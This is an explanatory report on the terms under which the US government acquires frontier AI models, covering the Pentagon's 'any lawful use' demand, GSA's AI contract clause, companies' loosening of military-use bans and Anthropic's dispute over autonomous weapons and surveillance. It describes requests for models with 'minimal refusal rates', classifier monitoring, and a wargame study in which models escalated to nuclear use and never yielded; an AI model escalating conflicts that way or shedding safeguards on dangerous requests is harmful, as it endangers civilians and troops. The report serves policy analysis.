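# The terms on which governments obtain frontier AI models, and what they do to developers' safety commitments

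## What is a government buying, and why do developers compete to sell it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. A few private companies build them, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta (Llama). Governments mostly buy or license frontier models instead of building their own, and they use them for work ranging from travel forms to intelligence analysis and the identification of military targets. In the summer of 2025, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

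In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed the terms of sale. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. Anthropic refused because it wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. A few years earlier, some of Anthropic's competitors had refused all military work.

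### Routes to a model

An agency can subscribe to a commercial service, much as a company would. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole US government, announced a deal that let an agency buy ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, for $1 (GSA, 2025). The model stays on computers that the developer or its cloud provider runs, and the agency's staff use it over the internet.

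Other agencies get a model inside a contractor's product. Palantir, a data analytics company, builds other firms' models into the software it sells to military and intelligence customers. In late 2024 Anthropic began offering Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies this way, on Palantir's platform and Amazon's cloud. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes the intended work as reviewing documents, finding patterns in large amounts of data and helping officials make decisions. Microsoft has a similar role for OpenAI. Its Azure cloud service won approval to run OpenAI's models at the highest security classification months before OpenAI had its own Pentagon contract, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). The agency deals with the contractor in these cases, so the developer may not deal directly with the people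 who use its model.

Governments do their most sensitive work on classified networks, which handle secret information and are cut off from the public internet. A model has to run inside the network, where the developer sees far less of what users do with it than on its public service. Anthropic reported that by July 2025 Claude was part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir, and that agencies across the national security community were also using a separate government version on Amazon's infrastructure.

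A government can obtain Meta's Llama with hardly any involvement from Meta. The company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model on their own machines. Scale AI, a data company, retrained Llama 3 to make Defense Llama, a product for tasks such as planning operations and analysing an adversary's vulnerabilities. Amazon and Snowflake, a data storage firm, have brought Llama to the US military branches in what Meta (2025) calls "highly sensitive environments and networks".

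The model a government gets by these routes is often different from the public one. Developers train public models to refuse dangerous requests, and many ordinary military tasks look dangerous. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help rank targets for drone strikes, ChatGPT refused (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). An intelligence analyst would run into such refusals constantly. Anthropic therefore built Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" (*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, 2025). The company says these models went through the same safety testing as its others.

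The Pentagon seems to have wanted more than that from OpenAI. A contract document obtained by The Intercept called for OpenAI to deliver "Mission Models" for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract did not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed version but withdrew the confirmation within hours, and a Pentagon spokesperson later said the phrase was in no active contract with OpenAI. In the version dated February 27, 2026, the government blacked out the text under the same heading. The episode is good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for but poor evidence of what OpenAI agreed to.

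### Limits on use, and two kinds of promise

A developer can limit the use of a model at several layers. It can train the model to decline certain requests. It can also add safeguards such as classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor a large one and can block it from certain actions. (OpenAI calls its whole set of protections a safety stack.) Finally, it can set written rules, both in a usage policy that applies to customers generally and in the contract with a particular customer. These layers can conflict: a government version may answer a question that the usage policy forbids the customer to ask, and a model may refuse a request that the contract permits. Where the model runs also matters. OpenAI argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its limits are easier to enforce because it supplies its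 models only through the cloud. How well each layer works once a government has the model depends a good deal on who controls the computers it runs on.

Developers also make two kinds of public promises about their models, known as safety commitments. The first is a use restriction, which forbids customers certain uses, such as building weapons. A developer's red lines are the restrictions it will not give up for any customer. The second kind covers the developer's own conduct. The developer promises to strengthen its protections or hold a model back if the model reaches a stated level of danger, for example by giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contain such promises. A government's insistence on any lawful use conflicts directly with use restrictions. It does not directly conflict with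 a promise to test a model and delay its release, though a developer in a hurry to supply a large customer may find that promise harder to keep.

### Why governments want the most capable models

The Pentagon's stated reason for buying frontier AI is rivalry. When it announced the 2025 agreements, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said that AI was changing the department's ability to "maintain strategic advantage over our adversaries" (CDAO 2025). Such an advantage is relative, so a model that was excellent last year provides none if an adversary now has a better one.

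There is also a technical reason, which is the kind of work the Pentagon wants the models to do. The same statement describes "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of steps by itself, such as searching files, comparing what it finds, running software and drafting a result. The chance of an error grows with each step. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent, it completes a 20-step task without error about 36 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). At 99 percent per step, the figure is about 82 percent. Real tasks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, since a model can sometimes catch its own mistakes, but it explains why a model that scores slightly worse on single questions can be far worse as an agent.

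Pentagon leaders had earlier held back from using commercial AI because it was not good enough. In November 2023 the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, cautioned that most commercial offerings "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles". Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has written on the military risks of language models, warned at about that time that their errors would lead to imprecise operations and harm to civilians. Better models have not removed her objection, but it gives a government set on using AI in military operations a safety reason, as well as a military one, to avoid an inferior model.

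Governments also want speed. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in drone and satellite imagery, reportedly raised the number of targets staff could process in a day from under 100 to about 1,000 with image recognition, and to 5,000 after it added language models. These figures do not measure how many of the targets were correct.

An older model would do for plenty of government work. An OpenAI source said that one use for the military version of ChatGPT was filling in travel forms. The Pentagon also has some interest in models for reasons other than capability. San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has made open models a priority, as an "American alternative" to the ones China publishes. Unlike with a closed model, the developer cannot take an open model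 back once the government has the weights. But in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and planning, where the adversary is also using AI, a government puts itself at a real disadvantage if it gives up the best model for one from a more obliging developer.

### How company policies loosened

In 2018 Google came under pressure to give up a military contract. It had taken the Maven contract in September 2017. Diane Greene, then head of its cloud business, called the contract limited and said it involved drone video and low-resolution object identification. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive to cancel it, and dozens resigned the next month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). On June 7 Google published AI principles in which it promised not to use AI for weapons or to "cause or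 directly facilitate injury to people", as quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Won't Use Artificial Intelligence for Weapons*.

Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, wrote that Google would honour its existing Maven contract but would not pursue follow-on contracts. She also promised continued work with the military on cybersecurity, productivity tools and healthcare, so Google gave up one kind of use but kept the military as a customer. People often call this Google's withdrawal from Maven, which slightly overstates what the company did. Palantir took over the Maven work.

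Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. The Intercept reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) that a rewritten policy had dropped "military and warfare". The new policy still prohibited users from harming people and gave developing or using weapons as an example. Screenshots of both versions in The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* confirm the change. OpenAI first said it had made the change for clarity and readability. A few days later, its spokesperson added that the company wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that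 the narrower rule could open a lucrative defence market.

Khlaaf saw the edit as a change of principle. The old policy prohibited specific activities, whereas the new one, she told The Intercept, "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". Much military activity is lawful. Two years later, the Pentagon's negotiators asked that legality be the only test of whether a use was allowed.

The old ban may not have restrained anyone much. According to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*, several OpenAI employees have said that the Pentagon was using the company's models while the ban was in force. Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and a contract with the Pentagon. If the employees are right, access through a contractor had made the usage policy ineffective before OpenAI changed it.

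Meta followed in November 2024. Its published rules for Llama barred military uses, but Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that the company was making the model available to US agencies and contractors "working on national security applications". He justified this by pointing to the United States' place in a global race for AI leadership. Meta extended the offer to allied governments in September 2025 and gave much the same reason in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025).

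Google came last, removing its 2018 weapons pledge, which had also covered surveillance, in February 2025. The Intercept, in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes this as reversing a self-imposed ban. Five months later Google had a Pentagon agreement for frontier AI, which Kelly (2025), a Google vice president, presented as building on a "long-standing collaboration with the Pentagon".

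OpenAI, Meta and Google relaxed their rules within about thirteen months of one another. The timing is consistent with each being unwilling to leave the market to the others, though none gave that as its reason. OpenAI cited clarity and its mission, and Meta cited a race between countries. Staff resistance had swayed Google in 2018, but it did not stop any of the three this time. Anthropic was not a lone holdout, since it entered the market through Palantir at about the same time as Meta, and its models were on classified networks by mid-2025.

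### The 2025 agreements

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's agreement dates from June, according to the contract database HigherGov. The agreements are prototype "other transaction agreements", which free the Pentagon from most ordinary procurement rules for experimental work.

The companies described the awards differently. OpenAI wrote about improving health care for service members and their families, analysing purchasing data and supporting cyber defence, and said all uses had to follow its usage policies. The Pentagon's notice of the same award covered both back-office functions and frontline warfighting (Breaking Defense, 2025). Anthropic wrote about building prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning trained further on the military's own material, and working with defence experts to anticipate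 how adversaries might misuse AI. xAI used the occasion to introduce a product line called Grok for Government, in the same summer that an update had led Grok to produce racist and antisemitic comments (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

In 2026, The Intercept obtained over 400 pages of contract documents through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, though the government had heavily redacted many of them. The readable parts describe a working partnership more than a purchase of software. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications from logistics and intelligence to warfighting. These prototypes became the basis of the tools the Pentagon later put on its classified networks.

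All four agreements provide for information sharing in both directions. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models, brief it on how the models perform and where the technology is heading, and comment on its plans for adopting AI. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets drawn from military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its strategies for future AI use. Google also agreed to give briefings on how adversaries use AI and seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, simulations in which participants talk through a scenario and decide what they would do.

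The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that a company reporting on the dangers of its own product has a conflict of interest, and said she would prefer independent assessors. The Pentagon has a reason to ask developers, who know things about an unreleased model that no outsider can, but that doesn't justify relying on them alone.

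A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement gives company engineers a larger role. OpenAI agreed to place them inside the military to help government staff install and use its system. They may work in "warfighting support settings", which include combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region. The readable parts of the 2025 agreements contain nothing as specific.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that the documents cast doubt on the red lines of Anthropic and OpenAI, since both had signed contracts that mention work on "autonomous systems". This reads too much into the wording. The contracts list "autonomous systems" alongside intelligence analysis and cybersecurity as an area in which to refine models, and the term could refer to a supply drone as easily as a weapon. But Goodfriend has good grounds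 for her broader observation that the companies were much more involved in military planning than their public statements had suggested.

### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff use these models through GenAI.mil, an internal website the department launched in December 2025. It offers commercial chatbots and agent-building tools to about 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini for Government was the first model on it, and officials promised Claude, ChatGPT and Grok soon after. ChatGPT and Grok became available on August 31, 2026, but Claude did not, because of the dispute over terms (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

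GenAI.mil handles information up to Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's category for sensitive material that is not classified. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) lists the platform among the department's priority projects, with planned access "at multiple classification levels". After five months, the Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents, according to a statement in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). The user count includes anyone who has used the platform, so it is a poor measure of how many people depend on it. The military version of ChatGPT is for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, and has much the same features as the commercial version.

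### What developers gain

The Pentagon has so far committed far less money than the announced contract values. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists awards to Anthropic and Google valued at $200 million each, but the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 of each at signing, or about one percent. The entry for a third firm, AIQ Phase LLC, which appears to be xAI's contracting company, has the same figures. OpenAI's agreement still showed only about $2 million committed in March 2026, according to HigherGov. The $200 million is the most the government may spend under each agreement, and no company can book it as revenue.

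The contracts that could come later give developers a stronger reason to compete. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that much of the Pentagon's AI spending has gone to Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and related systems for 2026, and is spending up to $9 billion on data centres and computing. A developer already working with the department can hope for a share of such budgets. OpenAI's price of $1 per agency makes more sense as a way into government work than as a source of income.

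Entering the government market takes time, because a supplier needs staff with security clearances and a product that the government has approved for each level of secrecy. Companies that already have both hold an advantage over new entrants. Google was the only supplier on GenAI.mil for almost nine months, during which more than a million people became used to Gemini.

The work also gives developers influence over the Pentagon's plans. Under Google's 2025 agreement, the company is to "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI, and all four companies comment on plans that will shape what the Pentagon buys next. In a separate study of the military AI business, the Brennan Center warns that industry leaders are taking on a larger role in policy on the acquisition, testing and oversight of technologies in which they have a financial stake.

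A model is also hard to remove once it is in place. Staff build their routines around it, and contractors fit their software to it and test the combination. Replacing the model means repeating much of this work. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command was using Claude in the bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's products.

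Pentagon officials noticed that this kind of foothold gives the developer bargaining power. Michael said in May 2026 that the department had lined up several providers after finding its single partner unwilling to work on the Pentagon's terms, the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. By then the department had signed agreements with a group of other companies for classified networks. When ChatGPT and Grok became available on GenAI.mil that August, an official told Vincent that the department was building a system "that prevents AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on a single supplier.

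## What conditions does the US government put in its AI contracts?

The term that Anthropic refused in February 2026 comes from a memorandum that Defense Secretary Hegseth signed on January 9. Civilian agencies use other documents, written by the White House budget office and the General Services Administration (GSA). These cover more subjects, including data ownership and the software's country of origin. GSA rewrote its contract clause twice in 2026 after contractors complained.

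### The January 2026 memorandum

The AI strategy that Hegseth signed for the Department of War (2026) is mostly about speed, but it also sets contract terms. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the under secretary for acquisition, within 180 days (by July 8, 2026), to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services.

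The order makes no exception for unclassified work, small purchases or contracts already signed. But Hegseth addressed it to his own officials, so it binds a developer only once a contracting officer writes the term into that developer's contract. The memorandum contains the phrase but no contract clause, which Hegseth left to the under secretary to draft.

That leaves some doubt about what a developer has to change. On a narrow reading, it has to drop only the parts of its usage policy that forbid lawful military uses, and the model can still refuse what its training leads it to refuse. On a broad reading, the developer also has to remove the model's refusals of lawful requests, because a model that declines a lawful targeting request constrains the military as much as a written rule does. The Pentagon's request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" suggests that some officials held the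 broad view. On either reading, only developers whose use restrictions go further than the law have to change their policies. Anthropic, for example, would have had to give up two red lines.

Hegseth also told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this "a primary procurement criterion". Developers can still hold back a dangerous model without breaking this condition, because the 30 days start only at public release. But a government version often behaves differently from the public one, as Claude Gov does, and the developer has a month to adapt it, test it again and install it on government networks. The deadline therefore puts pressure on developers that have promised to test models before deployment, especially those that test each version separately.

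The memorandum also loosens the government's own checks. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to remove, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. He dealt with "responsible AI" and ethical considerations in a separate passage, though Defense One (2026) counted them among the blockers too. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what people intend.) The developer's tests matter more if the government waives its own.

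Two further conditions affect who wins the work. Programme managers must insist on modular systems, in which another company can replace a component without the main contractor's help. This makes it easier for the Pentagon to drop a developer. The CDAO had 90 days, until April 9, to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", because Hegseth did not want models with "ideological 'tuning'". The idea came from a White House policy that already applied to most of the government.

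### The "unbiased AI" rules

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It sets two principles for the large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots) that agencies buy. The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Developers can therefore comply through disclosure, for example by letting users read the standing instructions that shape the answers.

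The budget office turned the principles into contract requirements that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to include these requirements in every new solicitation for a language model and to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. Where practicable, agencies should also amend existing contracts before extending them. An agency can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

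At a minimum, a vendor must hand over its acceptable use policy, a "card" summarising how the developer trained and tested the model, and guides for users, and must provide a way for users to report biased answers. Large developers publish most of this already. An agency can ask for much more if it thinks the planned use calls for it:

- the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question
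- the kinds of output that safety filters block
- results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics
- any training done outside the United States
- any changes made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations

Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding model weights where possible. He also recognised that a reseller may know little about the model it sells, in which case what an agency can learn depends on the developer's willingness to help.

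Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is fair, because even the information on the longer list comes from the vendor, and an agency that collects only the minimum learns what the developer has chosen to publish.

These rules do not require a developer to drop any use restriction. A civilian agency must collect the developer's usage policy as evidence about the product, whereas Hegseth wants the contract to override such policies. The neutrality principle affects how a developer trains its model and writes its system prompt. It affects safety commitments only indirectly, if an agency treats a safety refusal as an ideological judgment.

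The guidance also covers military departments. It exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow it for those too. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump’s ‘truth-seeking’* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon's principal director for contracting policy sent acquisition leaders a memo on buying AI in line with the two principles. The memo came seven months after the budget office's deadline for agencies to update their policies.

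### The GSA clause of March 2026

On March 6, 2026, GSA proposed adding an AI clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its set of standing contracts from which agencies order commercial products. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given civilian agencies a term close to the Pentagon's. It would have required the contractor to grant the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose".

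GSA's draft went further than Hegseth on refusals. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies", but the developer would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. In practice, a developer would have had to remove written restrictions, and probably also the system prompts and classifiers that enforce them, which are the easiest safeguards to switch off for one customer. It could have left trained refusals in place.

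An agency and a contractor could agree to revise the licence paragraph, including its refusal rule, for a particular order. A developer with red lines would therefore have had to persuade each agency separately. Agencies and contractors could not revise the paragraphs on American AI and unbiased AI in this way.

Under the strict data terms, the government would own everything its staff typed into the system, everything the system produced and any custom version of the model. The contractor could not train models on government data, had to keep it separate from other customers' data and had to delete it when the contract ended. Most of this is ordinary protection for a customer with confidential data. The terms also required "eyes off" handling, which meant the contractor's staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the service or respond to an incident, and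 had to log each access where the government could see it. This would make it hard for a developer to keep catching misuse by having people read flagged conversations.

Contractors had to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours, update the government daily until they had resolved it and keep the relevant logs for 90 days. They also had seven days to tell the government about any change that made the model more biased or weakened its "safety guardrails". This requirement seems to conflict with the ban on policy-based refusals, though both give the government control over how the model behaves. When a developer replaced a model, it had to make a reasonable effort to offer the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor update. This overlap protects an agency from a sudden change, whereas the Pentagon's 30-day rule is meant to get it the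 new model quickly.

The draft allowed only AI systems "developed and produced in the United States" and banned all foreign components. It also made contractors responsible for their suppliers' compliance, so a software firm that sold an agency a product built on another company's model was responsible for that developer's compliance. The clause overrode the developer's terms of service.

### What contractors objected to, and what changed

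GSA had planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts in the spring. It delayed this when companies asked for more time to comment, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. GSA published a revised draft on June 17.

The revision replaced the broad licence with one that let the government use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract, and only with its commercially available features (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the change. Crowell & Moring's comparison of the drafts does not cover the ban on policy-based refusals, so a developer would want to check whether the ban remains before relying on the narrower licence. GSA also replaced the ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize" the use of models under US control, and stated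 that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

Many objections remained, and the most practical came from companies that sell products built on other people's models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that such a company cannot guarantee that a model is neutral, stop the developer's staff from reviewing conversations, or force a large developer to change its standard terms. The Coalition asked GSA to excuse a contractor when the developer refuses to cooperate. It also objected that the government would own a model's output even when it drew on the contractor's own material, which could give the government the contractor's intellectual property without payment.

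The industry disagreed about who should carry the duties instead. BSA, a software trade association, wanted the clause limited to model developers and called the unbiased-AI requirements infeasible. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (quoted in Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Palantir and Microsoft also had major objections to the revised text (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The possible exclusion of open-source AI was among the main complaints.

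GSA largely adopted Nvidia's position. The final text, released at the end of September, passes the duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. Most of the duties therefore don't apply to a developer that publishes its weights and never sees an agency's data, as Meta can with Llama, but they do apply to one that runs the model for the agency. The prime contractor remains responsible overall and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. Rules on foreign control need not pass down to fully open models, whose makers publish the code and training data as well as the weights, but they still apply to models with only open weights.

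The phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly been removed. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to be accurate and objective and to admit uncertainty. That standard is easier to meet, but the government may still test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. If the government ends an order for cause, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the model, up to 25 percent of the order's value.

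The final clause also expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, whereas the June draft exempted models embedded in common products such as word processors. It does not cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. Contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), and the seven-day notice requirement for weakened guardrails remains. Will does not list a return to the March licence among the final changes.

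The clause took effect on October 19, 2026 as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that the agency can adopt without formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA set November 6 as the date for the update that would add the clause to the Schedule contracts. The agency still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, so the wording may change again.

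### Military and civilian terms compared

The two sets of terms overlap slightly, because military offices can also order through GSA. The military column lists the terms of the January memorandum.

| Condition | Military | Civilian | Safety commitment affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful use | March draft: any lawful government purpose. June draft: the contract's purposes only | Use restrictions |
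| Refusals | No usage policy limits on lawful military applications | March draft: none based on company policy, but no retraining | Use restrictions and the safeguards behind them |
| New models | In use within 30 days of public release | March draft: old and new side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor update | Testing before deployment |
| Objectivity | CDAO benchmarks | Reasonable efforts, with government tests | None directly |
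| Data | No term | No training on government data; limits on human review | Monitoring for misuse |
| Weakened safeguards | No term | Notice within seven days | Supports promises to maintain them |
| Country of origin | No term | Preference for models under US control | None |

The civilian terms moved away from "any lawful use" during 2026, while the Pentagon's did not. This may be partly because GSA had to ask for comments and answer to thousands of sellers, whereas Hegseth could give an order.

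### When one model serves every customer

A developer usually trains one large model and sells it to consumers, companies and agencies. Some government conditions affect only what the developer can vary by customer, such as the contract, the system prompt or the classifiers around the model, but others affect the weights, which all customers share. The developer can train a separate government version, but must then test, host and update it each time a new model comes out. It is cheaper to make the change for all customers if it would do no harm in the commercial market.

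On this reasoning, the accuracy and neutrality conditions should spread further than "any lawful use", because businesses also want accurate models and GSA's final wording expressly includes training. By contrast, a public chatbot that stopped refusing dangerous requests would be a liability.

Government terms can also spread through contracts. A software firm that accepts the GSA clause needs matching promises from the developer whose model it uses. A developer that gets the same request from hundreds of such firms may change its standard terms.

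So far, the evidence on refusals suggests that developers keep government and consumer models separate. Anthropic built Claude Gov, Scale AI built Defense Llama, and xAI created a government product line. The consumer version of ChatGPT still refused The Intercept's drone-target request in 2026, when OpenAI was already supplying the Pentagon. One request is weak evidence, but if looser refusals in government models had spilled over to consumer models, we would expect ChatGPT to have complied. GSA's March draft would have reinforced the separation by reserving any custom version for the government's exclusive use.

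Neutrality is harder to test. If a developer made its public model more even-handed in 2026, an outsider could not easily tell whether it was responding to the executive order or to its other customers.

Government business has most clearly affected other customers through developers' written policies. When OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" and Google dropped its weapons pledge, the changes applied to every customer, and OpenAI named national security work as a reason. Both companies acted before Hegseth's memorandum or the GSA clause existed, so the prospect of government business was enough to prompt the changes without a contract term requiring them.

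## Why did Anthropic refuse, and how did the government respond?

Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" term because it thought Claude was unsafe for killing without human control and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict lawful military operations. Much of what the two sides wrote to each other became public through Anthropic's lawsuits. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on August 27 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She ruled mostly for Anthropic, but her account rests largely on facts that neither side disputed.

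### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov through partner platforms in March 2025. The usage policy for this work was already looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

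The Pentagon at first accepted both prohibitions. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its AI office signed the $200 million agreement of July 2025. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the second of its two lawsuits, dates this change to September. Hegseth did not make "all lawful uses" a rule for the whole department until the following January.

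Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Both were narrower than they may sound. Lethal autonomous warfare usually means weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision, so Claude could still help a person choose targets, as Central Command reportedly had it do in Iran. The surveillance restriction protected only Americans.

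### Anthropic's reasons

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. They exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. In an email on January 15, Amodei wrote that his proposals came from knowing how "these particular models behave", including where they fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations.

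He argued that Claude could not yet operate fully autonomous weapons reliably and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. In a February 26 public statement quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that frontier models are "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and lack the judgment of trained soldiers.

Anthropic based this on its own training and testing of Claude, but there is also outside evidence. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced an intended action and chose its actual one, from options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. No model ever surrendered or fully gave way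 to its opponent, even when losing.

These results are a good reason not to let a language model decide when to escalate a war. They are much weaker evidence about weapons. Payne's models made a head of state's decisions in a written game, which did not test whether a model could tell a soldier from a farmer on a bad video feed, as an autonomous drone must. The models also played only each other, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better in the same scenarios. Developers have since released more capable models. Payne's work supports Amodei's general claim that the models' judgment is unproven, but the case against using Claude in a weapon depends on tests of that weapon.

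The Pentagon could run such tests. It and the cloud providers already evaluate every new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision, before approving it for operations. But Hegseth's January memorandum listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, which weakens the argument that a buyer with its own test programme doesn't need the seller to rule out a use in advance.

Amodei's argument about surveillance was partly about reliability too, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he mainly argued that AI enables a kind of surveillance that existing law was "not written to address". A person's location records, browsing history and social contacts may each reveal little, and the government can buy some of this data from brokers. Combining such records into a portrait of one person once took many analysts, which in practice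 protected almost everyone, but a model can do it for millions of people. Amodei told Michael that US law permits some domestic surveillance, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). A promise to stay within the law would therefore not have met his concern.

The case against autonomous weapons will weaken as models improve, because Amodei wrote only of what "today's technology" can safely do. But better models also make surveillance easier, so that objection will grow stronger until Congress changes the law.

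### The Pentagon's reasons

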